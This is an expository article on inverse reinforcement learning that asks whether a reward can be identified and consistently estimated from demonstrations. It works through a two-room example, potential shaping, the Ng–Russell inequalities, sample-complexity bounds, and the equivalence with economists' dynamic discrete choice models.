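# Does inverse reinforcement learning recover the true reward as demonstrations grow? Consistency and identifiability

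## What does it mean to recover a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from recordings of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, which is a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Researchers in IRL call the observed agent the expert, even if it is not skilled, and call the recordings demonstrations. A demonstration lists the expert's states and actions in order, without the rewards.

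Economists use such methods to infer preferences from people's choices, and engineers use them to teach machines tasks for which nobody can write a good score by hand. For Google Maps, researchers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

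The question arose in control theory before it reached machine learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and looked for the criteria that lead to it. A year later, according to the history in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. Russell (1998) brought the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms and pointed out that a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal, so they added heuristics to pick one. Since many rewards can fit even a perfectly known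 policy, it is not obvious that more demonstrations will lead to the true one.

### The decision problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s', a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Discounting makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead enters the total with weight γ^t, so the agent cares about

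r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total from state s onward. It is also useful to have the value of an action, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), with the sum over next states s'.

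Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that averaging such a reward over the next state gives a reward r(s,a) with the same values, but only for one particular set of transition probabilities.

An MDP with two rooms, A and B, can show most of what can go right or wrong. In each room the agent can stay or switch, and both actions always work. A step that begins in A earns 0 and a step that begins in B earns 1, whichever action the agent takes. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that goes to B and stays there earns a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 if it starts in B. If it starts in A, it earns 0 on the first step and then half of 2, for a total of 1.

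### Three models of the expert

An observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward turns into behaviour, because without one any behaviour is compatible with any reward. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate treat as standard.

An optimal expert always takes an action with the highest long-run reward. Its value function satisfies the Bellman equation V\*(s) = max Q\*(s,a), where the maximum is over actions and the star marks optimal values. This model is simple, but it doesn't allow for mistakes. In the two rooms, a step from B to A has probability zero under the true reward, so recording even one such step rules that reward out. Rawat and Rust raise the same difficulty for human data, where different people in the same observed situation usually do different things.

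A Boltzmann-rational expert computes the optimal values Q\* and then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q\*(s,a)), where β is a positive number and a larger β means fewer mistakes. This is slightly odd because the expert evaluates each action as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, even though it will keep making mistakes.

The soft-optimal expert removes that inconsistency by building the randomness into the goal. It maximises discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the expert spreads its probability over the actions. The weight λ is the temperature. To see what such an expert does, fix a state and let it pick probabilities q(a) that maximise

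Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σ q(a) log q(a).

At the maximum, Q(s,a) − λ log q(a) must be the same number for every action; otherwise the expert would gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Putting this back into the objective gives the best attainable value, and with it the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum over actions.

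The policy is the softmax of the action values:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with the sum over actions a'.

The equation has exactly one solution, even though V appears on both sides (Q contains it). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the short proof. Changing every action value by at most some amount changes the log-sum by at most that amount, and the discount then multiplies the change by γ. Each pass through the equation therefore shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous value, so repeated passes converge to the same solution from any starting point. A given reward thus produces exactly one soft-optimal policy, whereas an optimal expert may have several policies to choose from when actions tie.

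As λ shrinks to zero, the softmax puts all its weight on the best action, so the soft-optimal expert becomes optimal. For any λ above zero, every action has positive probability.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people want entropy for its own sake. Skalse and Abate partly defend the entropy term because it roughly captures a preference for plans that tolerate mistakes. For example, someone who makes errors may sensibly prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that are easy to miss. In economists' account, the agent always chooses its best action but also responds to private, momentary influences that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if those influences are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but skewed, with mean zero and a scale that matches λ, this account gives the same equations and the same distribution of recorded behaviour as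 the entropy account. No number of recordings can therefore distinguish the two, and the mathematics of the soft-optimal expert does not require anyone to value randomness.

### The two rooms, solved forward

Take λ = 1. Both rooms offer the same two destinations and differ only in the reward, so V(B) = V(A) + 1. The soft Bellman equation for room A is then

V(A) = log(exp(0.5 V(A)) + exp(0.5 V(A) + 0.5)) = 0.5 V(A) + log(1 + e^0.5),

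which gives V(A) = 2 log(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 1.948 and V(B) ≈ 2.948. The rest follows from these two numbers.

| Room | Action | Next room | Reward | Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0.974 | 0.378 |
| A | switch | B | 0 | 1.474 | 0.622 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 2.474 | 0.622 |
| B | switch | A | 1 | 1.974 | 0.378 |

The expert heads for B with probability 0.622 from either room, which is a rather weak preference. The values include the entropy bonus. Of the 1.948 that the expert expects from room A, only 0.622 is discounted reward and the other 1.326 is entropy. An optimal expert would collect a reward of 1 from the same room. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of heading for B to 0.993.

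A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 also heads for B with probability 0.622, but the two experts match only because the rooms are symmetric. Suppose room B loses its exit, so an agent there can only stay. The Boltzmann-rational expert in A still switches with probability 0.622. The soft-optimal expert switches with probability 0.550, because moving to B now gives up all future choice, and with it all future entropy. The same reward now produces two different policies, so an observer who assumed the wrong model would infer the wrong reward from either.

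### From recordings to policy, and from policy to reward

The inverse problem has two parts, which Cao and colleagues treat separately. The first is estimating the policy and the transition probabilities, which is ordinary statistics. The policy estimate is the fraction of visits to state s in which the expert took action a, and it converges to π(a|s) with probability one if the expert visits every state infinitely often. Counting which states follow each state and action gives the transition probabilities in the same way. To guarantee enough visits, Cao and colleagues need only a mild condition on the environment, that some sequence of actions leads with positive probability from any state to any other. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so under this condition it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

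In the two-room example, the estimate of 0.622 has a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 visits to A and about 0.005 after 10,000. An optimal expert's behavior in A would be harder to estimate, because a single long recording of the expert contains at most one step that begins there.

The other part involves no sampling error. Suppose the observer knows π and P exactly, along with γ, λ and the behavioural model. Does only one reward produce that policy? Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the policy determines how much better one action is than another in the same state. In room A the log-odds of switching are log(0.622/0.378) = 0.5, which is the gap between the two Q values. Room B gives a second gap, but a reward on two rooms and two actions has four entries, and two equations cannot determine four unknowns. Potential shaping, which trades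 immediate reward against later value, accounts for the remaining freedom.

So more recordings improve the estimate of the policy, and they do nothing about the slack.

### Identifiability and consistency

An estimator is consistent if it converges to its target as observations accumulate. This means that for any margin ε > 0, the probability that the estimate misses by more than ε goes to zero, whichever permitted value is the true one. Identifiability concerns only the target. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, call two structures observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data, and call a model identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. Their example is a normally distributed variable with mean µ₁ − µ₂. With enough observations we can determine the difference, but infinitely many pairs share it, so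 we can't determine the true pair from any sample. Adding an assumption such as µ₂ = 3µ₁ makes both values identifiable.

For rewards, the corresponding set contains every reward that yields the observed policy under the assumed behavioural model. These are the compatible rewards, and the reward is identifiable when, for every policy that could arise, the set has exactly one member. Identifiability depends on the assumptions about the expert and about which rewards are possible, not on the choice of algorithm.

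If the reward is not identifiable, no estimator of it can be consistent. Suppose that two different rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy in the same environment from the same starting state. The demonstrations then have the same distribution under both rewards, and so does any estimate computed from them, at every sample size. A consistent estimator would have to be close to r₁ with probability approaching one if r₁ is the true reward, and likewise for r₂. Let "close" mean within less than half the distance between r₁ and r₂. The estimate cannot be close to both, so the two probabilities add up to at most one, but consistency requires their sum to approach two.

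The converse is nearly true. Dufour and Hsiao regard identifiability and the existence of a consistent estimator as equivalent in most practical cases, though they mention pathological models that are identifiable but have no consistent estimator. In IRL, the practical worry is that the inversion takes the logarithm of the policy, which magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the expert takes some action once in a thousand visits, an estimate of two in a thousand is a tiny error in the policy but shifts the inferred Q(s,a) − V(s) by 0.69 at λ = 1. Convergence theorems have to control such errors as well as establish uniqueness.

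### What "up to a constant" and "up to scale" allow

No reward can be identified exactly from behaviour in this setting. Adding 10 to every reward in the two rooms raises each value by 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, which leaves every comparison between actions, and so the expert's behaviour, unchanged. Researchers therefore settle for identifying the reward up to a constant, which means that all the compatible rewards have the form r + c, with the same number c added everywhere. In the two rooms, that would mean learning that B's reward is exactly 1 higher than A's, without learning either reward. This loses little, since only differences in reward matter for choice in a process that never stops.

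A reward is identified up to scale when the compatible rewards are positive multiples of one another. Tripling every reward does not change how an optimal expert ranks its actions, so its behaviour cannot reveal the scale. A soft-optimal expert with a known temperature λ is more informative, because doubling the rewards in the two rooms raises the probability of heading for B from 0.622 to 0.731. But doubling λ as well returns the probability to 0.622, so an observer who does not know λ can at best learn the ratio r/λ. Defining consistency then means either fixing the free constant by convention, for example by setting one reward to zero, or requiring convergence only of quantities that every compatible reward shares.

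### Why a copy of the behaviour may not be enough

How to judge an inferred reward depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate write that whether the inferred preferences are the real ones does not matter for imitation, as long as they help, but is crucial for understanding what an agent wants. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend judging an inferred reward by how well the behaviour it leads to scores on the true reward. By that measure, if an optimal expert's true reward in room B is 1, an inferred reward of 5 there is a perfect answer, because the expert goes to B under either reward.

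The other reason is to predict behavior after something changes. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the observation that a reward transfers to a new environment better than a policy does, because even a slight change in the transitions can make the old policy useless. Economists call a version of this the Lucas critique. People adjust their decision rules when the government changes its rules, so patterns fitted under the old rules mislead under the new ones. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so there is no record of what drivers do when the tax falls. Economists estimated the preferences behind Danish car ownership and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut carbon emissions.

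Suppose the controls in the two-room example are rewired so that the action labelled "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it where it is. A copy of the old policy still chooses "switch" in A and "stay" in B, each with probability 0.622, so it now ends up in A most of the time. An observer who knows that the reward is 1 higher in B than in A can solve the rewired problem and correctly predict that the expert will still head for B.

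## What does a perfectly optimal expert reveal about its reward?

An optimal expert shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one visit to each state reveals the whole policy, and further demonstrations add no new information. It is harder to determine which rewards make that policy optimal and how much those rewards have in common.

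### Kalman's problem

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, set out to find every cost for which a given controller is optimal. Kalman assumed a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear controller with one control variable, states that can all be measured, and a quadratic cost. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, tried to use the theory to find out what human operators optimise, but their results were inconclusive. The cost must be restricted in some way because, as they point out, if any cost is allowed, every controller is optimal for some cost, even a controller that makes the system unstable.

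Whether an optimal controller reveals its cost depends on what form the cost may take, as a one-variable example shows. Let x be a deviation that grows if left alone, dx/dt = x + u, and let the controller apply the correction u = −3x. If the cost is known to have the form qx² + u², added up over time, only q = 3 makes this controller optimal, so the observer can recover the cost up to scale. If the cost may also contain a multiple of xu, infinitely many costs make the same controller optimal, including 5x² + 2xu + u². The weaker correction u = −1.5x also brings x back to zero, but it is not optimal for qx² + u² with any q ≥ 0. It is optimal for 1.25x² + 2xu + u², which includes the product term.

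Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved more generally that once the cost may include products of state and control, every linear system with simple (nondynamic) feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost. The answer q = 3 seemed unique only because of the assumption about the cost, and watching the controller for longer would not have tested that assumption.

### The Ng and Russell condition

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal in an MDP. In the simplest case, there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, so we can write it as a vector R. We can relabel the actions so that the expert takes a1 in every state. Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s contains the probabilities P(s'|s,a).

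The expert's values satisfy V = R + γP_a1 V, and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R.

The inverse of I − γP_a1 always exists because it equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, in which each term covers one time step further ahead than the last.

The policy is optimal exactly when the expert can't gain by taking another action once and then going back to a1. If no such departure helps in any state, V satisfies the Bellman equation, and the optimal value function is that equation's only solution. So for every other action a, and in every state,

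R + γP_a1 V ≥ R + γP_a V.

The immediate reward cancels because both actions start from the same state. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives the condition

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a other than a1.

In words, the expert's action must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. With n states and k actions, this condition gives n(k − 1) linear inequalities in R. The rewards that satisfy each inequality lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form a cone. If two rewards are in the cone, so are their sum and all their positive multiples.

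### Rewards that always fit

The zero reward satisfies every inequality, whatever the expert does, because every policy is optimal when no action earns anything. Any constant reward also satisfies them, because it adds the same amount to V in every state, and that amount cancels out of each comparison.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying R by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They treat this as a choice of units, like dollars or cents, and remove it by rescaling each non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) then count as the same answer. They also don't require an algorithm to recognise a zero reward. An agent with zero reward may behave exactly like one that has preferences, so an algorithm that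 always recognised the zero reward would misjudge some agents that do have preferences.

I find the remaining ambiguity more troubling: rewards that still differ after rescaling and all make the observed policy optimal.

Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental, because observing the expert in further environments can reduce it. The zero reward can also make the problem look worse than it is. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward cannot explain arbitrary behaviour once the expert also values entropy, and objects that researchers often cite constant rewards as proof that IRL is hopeless in general.

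### The two rooms with an optimal expert

In the two-room example, an optimal expert switches in A and stays in B, so a1 always leads to B and the other action always leads to A. With γ = 0.5, the expert's values are V(A) = r(A) + r(B) and V(B) = 2r(B). Both inequalities come down to V(B) ≥ V(A), or

r(B) ≥ r(A).

If the expert is never indifferent, the inequality is strict. The true reward, 0 in A and 1 in B, satisfies it, but so do 0 and 100, or −3 and −2.9. More recordings would show the same two choices, so even unlimited data determines only which room has the higher reward, not how much higher it is.

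The magnitude of the reward matters when the expert faces a trade-off. Suppose that leaving A incurs a one-off penalty, in the same units as the reward. Under the true reward, moving to B gains 1 in total discounted reward, so the expert moves if the penalty is below 1. An observer who inferred a reward of 0.1 in B would wrongly predict that the expert stays in A when the penalty is 0.5.

With more rooms, the recordings don't show even the expert's full ranking of them. If there is a third room, C, and the agent can move freely among all three, an expert that always heads for B shows that B is the best room, but not whether it prefers A to C.

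All this assumes a state-only reward. If the reward may depend on the action too, the ordering of A and B also disappears. Each of the following rewards makes it optimal to head for B and stay there:

| Reward | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays for the expert's own actions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pays more in A than in B | 1.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

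Under the last reward, either action in A yields more than either action in B. The expert still leaves A because leaving yields 2, and it doesn't return because it would lose more by switching back than it would gain by collecting the 2 again. The third reward is a version of an example from Cao and colleagues, who let the reward for the expert's action differ from state to state. With such differences, the expert's behavior may not be optimal. For example, if switching in A yielded 100 and staying in B yielded 1, the expert would do better to leave B and collect the 100 again.

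Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the rewards that share the same optimal actions. Any function Ψ(s) can serve as the value function. Each optimal action then has reward Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s')|s,a], and every other action can have any reward below the value of this expression for that action. The last row of the table comes from Ψ(A) = 3 and Ψ(B) = 2. When each state has one optimal action, this construction has as many free parameters as the reward has entries, so the observed policy limits the four entries in the two rooms but does not impose any equation between them.

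### Choosing the reward with the largest margin

Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from its alternatives. Write F_a(s) for the row of (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ that belongs to state s. Their linear programme then maximises

Σ min F_a(s)·R − w Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over states and the minimum is over actions other than a1. The constraints are F_a(s)·R ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The first sum is the expert's margin over the next best action. Without the bound R_max, multiplying R by a large number could increase that margin for ever. The penalty, with weight w, favours rewards that are zero in most states. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, these are heuristics for what makes a good explanation, and other heuristics are possible.

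In the two rooms, F_a(s) is (−1, 1) in both states, so the programme maximises

2(r(B) − r(A)) − w(|r(A)| + |r(B)|).

If w is below 2, the solution is r(B) = R_max and r(A) = −R_max. If w is above 2, the solution is the zero reward. The inferred difference between the rooms is therefore either 2R_max or zero, and the analyst chose both R_max and w. With R_max = 10 and w below 2, the programme returns a difference of 20 when the true difference is 1, and more data cannot correct this error.

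The demonstrations don't support choosing a reward with a large margin either. Under any reward that makes the expert's actions strictly best, an optimal expert takes those actions with probability one, so all such rewards explain the data equally well. A large margin would be evidence only if we had an independent reason to think that experts tend to have rewards under which mistakes lose a lot of reward. Amin and Singh note that behaviour in a second environment can rule out the reward that a large-margin rule selected in the first.

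### What a "correct" reward means in the sample bounds

Some theorems nevertheless guarantee a correct reward from enough data. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) gave what they believe is the first IRL algorithm with a formal guarantee. They assume the observer knows the expert's policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities. Errors in those estimates shift the vectors F_a(s), so a reward that satisfies the estimated inequalities may violate the true ones.

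To leave room for such errors, they require β-strict separability, which means that some reward R\*, whose absolute values sum to 1, satisfies F_a(s)·R\* ≥ β > 0 in every state for every action other than a1. The two-room expert meets this requirement with β = 1. An expert that stayed put in both rooms would fail it, because its behaviour requires both r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(A), which only a constant reward satisfies. Larger environments also have borderline cases, in which some non-constant rewards fit but none makes the expert's actions strictly best. The slightest error in the estimated transitions can then rule those rewards out or admit rewards that do not fit.

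Their algorithm minimises the sum of the absolute rewards subject to F̂_a(s)·R ≥ 1, where the hat marks an estimate. The number 1 rules out the zero reward. Suppose that every entry of the estimated vectors is within ε of the truth, with ε < β. Then R\*/(β − ε) satisfies the estimated inequalities, so the absolute values of the solution R̂ sum to at most 1/(β − ε). Going back from the estimated vectors to the true ones lowers each product by at most ε times that sum, which gives

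F_a(s)·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε).

The right-hand side is at least zero whenever ε ≤ β/2, and then the expert's policy is optimal for R̂ under the true transitions.

It remains to count how many samples make the error that small. Komanduru and Honorio show that the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · [((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ).

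Here d is the largest number of possible next states for any state and action, and α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state from the starting state in one step. For fixed γ and α, the required number of samples grows like (d²/β²) log(nk). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 11,800 samples for the two rooms, which is very conservative for an environment with four deterministic transitions. A small β greatly increases the number of samples required. In the paper's experiments, β is about 0.0032, which makes 1/β² nearly 100,000.

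In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) derived a lower bound of order n log n for the same goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) extends separability to continuous states, and in its simulations β strongly affects how many samples the algorithm needs.

In all three papers, an inferred reward succeeds if it makes the observed policy optimal, at least approximately in the continuous case. The 2019 experiments used 30 randomly generated MDPs at each of two sizes and checked whether F_a(s)·R̂ ≥ 0 held under the true transitions. With enough samples, the new algorithm passed in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's programme and several other methods passed far less often. This is an advantage for reproducing the policy, but the check does not compare the inferred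 reward with a true one, and the zero reward would pass it without any data.

In the two rooms, the algorithm minimises |r(A)| + |r(B)| subject to r(B) − r(A) ≥ 1. The true reward is one solution, but so is −1 in A and 0 in B, and so is every reward between the two. The difference is exactly 1 in all of them, which is right only because the true difference happens to equal the number in the constraint. If B were worth 5, the expert would behave the same way and the algorithm would still return a difference of 1. More samples can identify the cone of compatible rewards and make R̂ more likely to lie in it, but they do not bring R̂ closer to the true reward within the cone.

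In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) guarantee a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, but they say their algorithm may never recover that reward.

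## What does an expert that chooses with some randomness reveal?

An optimal expert in the two-room example shows that B is the better room, but not by how much. A soft-optimal expert sometimes takes the worse action, but less often when that action loses more reward, so the frequency of its mistakes measures how much reward they lose.

Randomness helps identify the reward only if it depends on the reward. Suppose an expert has two actions and takes the better one nine times out of ten, however much reward it loses the rest of the time. Its policy reveals only which action is better, so it is consistent with the same rewards as an optimal expert's policy.

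Mistakes also have to be frequent enough to record. At λ = 0.05, the soft-optimal expert heads for A about once in 22,000 visits, and at λ = 0.01 about once in 5 × 10²¹. But for any λ above zero, an observer with unlimited recordings can learn the exact policy, so we can assume the observer has it.

### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that is compatible with such a policy. Fix the transition probabilities, γ, λ and a policy π that gives every action positive probability. Then for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the value function:

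r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a].

There cannot be more than one. For a soft-optimal expert, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a] − V(s).

If V is v, this equation can be solved for r in only one way, and the solution is the formula above.

It remains to check that this reward really produces π and v. Put v into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. The value of action a is then r(s,a) + γE[v(s')|s,a], which equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s) by the choice of r. So the right-hand side is

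λ log Σ exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to one. This means that v solves the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the expert's value function, and the softmax formula then returns π as its policy. Cao and colleagues prove the last step from scratch, by looking at the states where the true value function exceeds v by the most and by the least and showing that both differences are zero.

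The theorem allows v to take any value in each state, and the formula turns every choice of v into a reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| entries. The policy's probabilities must sum to one in each state, so the policy gives |A| − 1 independent constraints on the reward per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. That leaves |S| free numbers, one for each state, so the two-room example has two.

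The missing information is how the expert's preference divides between the present and the future. In room A, the gap of 0.5 between the two Q values breaks down as

[r(A,switch) − r(A,stay)] + 0.5 [V(B) − V(A)] = 0.5.

The first bracket is what the expert gains immediately by switching, and the second is what it gains from being in B afterwards. The policy determines their sum, but any split between the two terms is consistent with it.

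The same thing happens in a random version of Kalman's problem. Cao and colleagues consider a one-variable system with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, whose reward is a quadratic function of state and action with six coefficients. The soft-optimal controller draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the state, so three numbers describe its policy: a slope, an intercept and a variance. That leaves three degrees of freedom in the reward, which correspond to the three coefficients of a quadratic value function.

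### Potential shaping

Take two compatible rewards r₁ and r₂, with value functions v₁ and v₂, and let Φ = v₂ − v₁. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the policy term and leaves

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')|s,a].

This is potential shaping. Any two compatible rewards differ by it, and shaping a compatible reward with any function Φ gives another compatible reward. (Some authors reverse the sign, which makes no difference because Φ can be any function.)

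Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment. But in a fixed environment, many other changes to the reward also keep an optimal expert's policy optimal. Cao and colleagues proved that for a soft-optimal expert, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the expert's policy the same.

To see why shaping leaves behaviour alone, add up the extra reward along a recording that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Averaged over the random transitions, the discounted total is

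[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + γ²[Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₃)] + …

Every term after the first cancels, so the sum is Φ(s₀). All plans that begin in the same state therefore gain the same amount, and the agent has no reason to change its choice. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so the argument still holds.

If Φ is the same number c in every state, shaping adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless, and it accounts for one of the |S| free dimensions. The other |S| − 1 change how rewards compare with one another.

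### A rival reward in the two rooms

Take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2. Shaping the true reward gives these four entries:

- Staying in A: 0 + 0 − 0 = 0
- Moving from A to B: 0 + 0 + 1 = 1
- Staying in B: 1 − 2 + 1 = 0
- Moving from B to A: 1 − 2 − 0 = −1

The rival reward pays nothing for being in either room. It pays 1 for moving to B and charges 1 for moving back.

The soft Bellman equation gives the same policy under the rival reward. The values are V(A) ≈ 1.948 and V(B) ≈ 0.948, so the expert is now worse off in B than in A. From A, staying has a Q value of 0.974 and switching has 1.474. From B, staying has 0.474 and switching has −0.026. In both rooms, the action that leads to B has a Q value 0.5 higher than the alternative, so the expert still chooses it with probability 0.622.

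The rival reward can be read as the true reward given in advance. Under the true reward, an agent that moves to B and stays there collects 1 on every later step, which is worth 1 at the time of the move. Under the rival reward, the agent receives that total when it moves, and if it leaves B, it has to return the part it has not yet earned. An agent that starts in B never receives the advance, so it collects nothing by staying there, whereas it would collect 2 under the true reward.

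No amount of data can distinguish the two rewards, because every recording has the same probability under both. An observer who starts out thinking them equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule will still think so after a billion steps. But the two rewards can lead to different behaviour if the environment changes.

Other choices of v give stranger rewards. All four rows below produce the same soft-optimal policy.

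| v(A) | v(B) | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.948 | 2.948 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.948 | 0.948 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5.948 | 2.948 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.474 | −0.974 |

In the third row, every action in A has a higher reward than every action in B, so a policy with some randomness does not even reveal which room has the higher rewards. The last row sets v to zero and treats the whole preference as immediate reward, so the expert gains nothing by looking ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods in effect assume a constant value function, which implies a short-sighted expert.

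Starting in A, the expert can move to B and stay there forever, or stay in A forever. The first plan earns a total discounted reward of r(A,switch) + r(B,stay), and the second earns 2r(A,stay). The first total is larger by 1 under all four rewards. An optimal expert reveals only that this difference is not negative. The soft-optimal expert also reveals its size, but this is the advantage of one whole plan over another.

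Cao and colleagues also demonstrated the problem numerically. They generated a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, with γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, and gave a fitting procedure the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. They ran the procedure from six random starting points, each time searching for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy. Every run matched the policy closely, with errors on the order of one in ten thousand, but none found the true reward. A reward in this environment has 50 entries and the policy provides only 40 constraints, which leaves 10 numbers undetermined. The runs differed only in their starting points, so those determined which compatible reward each run approached.

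### The same model in economics

Economists had encountered this problem earlier in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose from a short list of options, such as workers choosing between job offers. These models replace the entropy bonus with shocks, which are private influences on each choice. Kang proved that the two accounts are equivalent when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution.

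Take λ = 1. In state s, the person draws an independent shock ε(a) for each action, with mean zero, and picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). A Gumbel variable with location ν falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−ν))). The highest of several independent Gumbel variables falls below x only if all of them do, so we multiply their probabilities:

exp(−e^(−x) Σ e^ν), with the sum over the actions' locations ν.

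This is another Gumbel distribution, with location log Σ e^ν. The mean of a Gumbel variable is its location plus a fixed number, so the expected value of the best option is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), which is the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. A similar calculation gives the soft-optimal expert's other equation, in which the person chooses action a with the softmax probability. If the shocks have a nonzero mean, every value shifts by the same constant and the choices stay the same.

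The entropy bonus reappears as the average shock of the chosen action. People tend to choose an action when its shock is high, and they choose an unattractive action only when its shock is very high. When they choose action a, its shock averages −log π(a|s). In room A, this average is 0.974 when the agent stays and 0.474 when it switches. Weighting these by the choice probabilities gives 0.663, the entropy of the policy.

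Because the two models are the same, they leave the same ambiguity in the reward. Given the same transitions and discount factor, two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ by a potential. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with this result in 2002, 19 years before Cao and colleagues stated it for the entropy-regularized model. Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action, the anchor action, is known in every state.

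### How much other experts leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out the reward's ambiguity for many data sources by asking which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, even with unlimited data. They let the reward r(s,a,s') depend on the next state as well, which adds another way to change the reward without changing the data.

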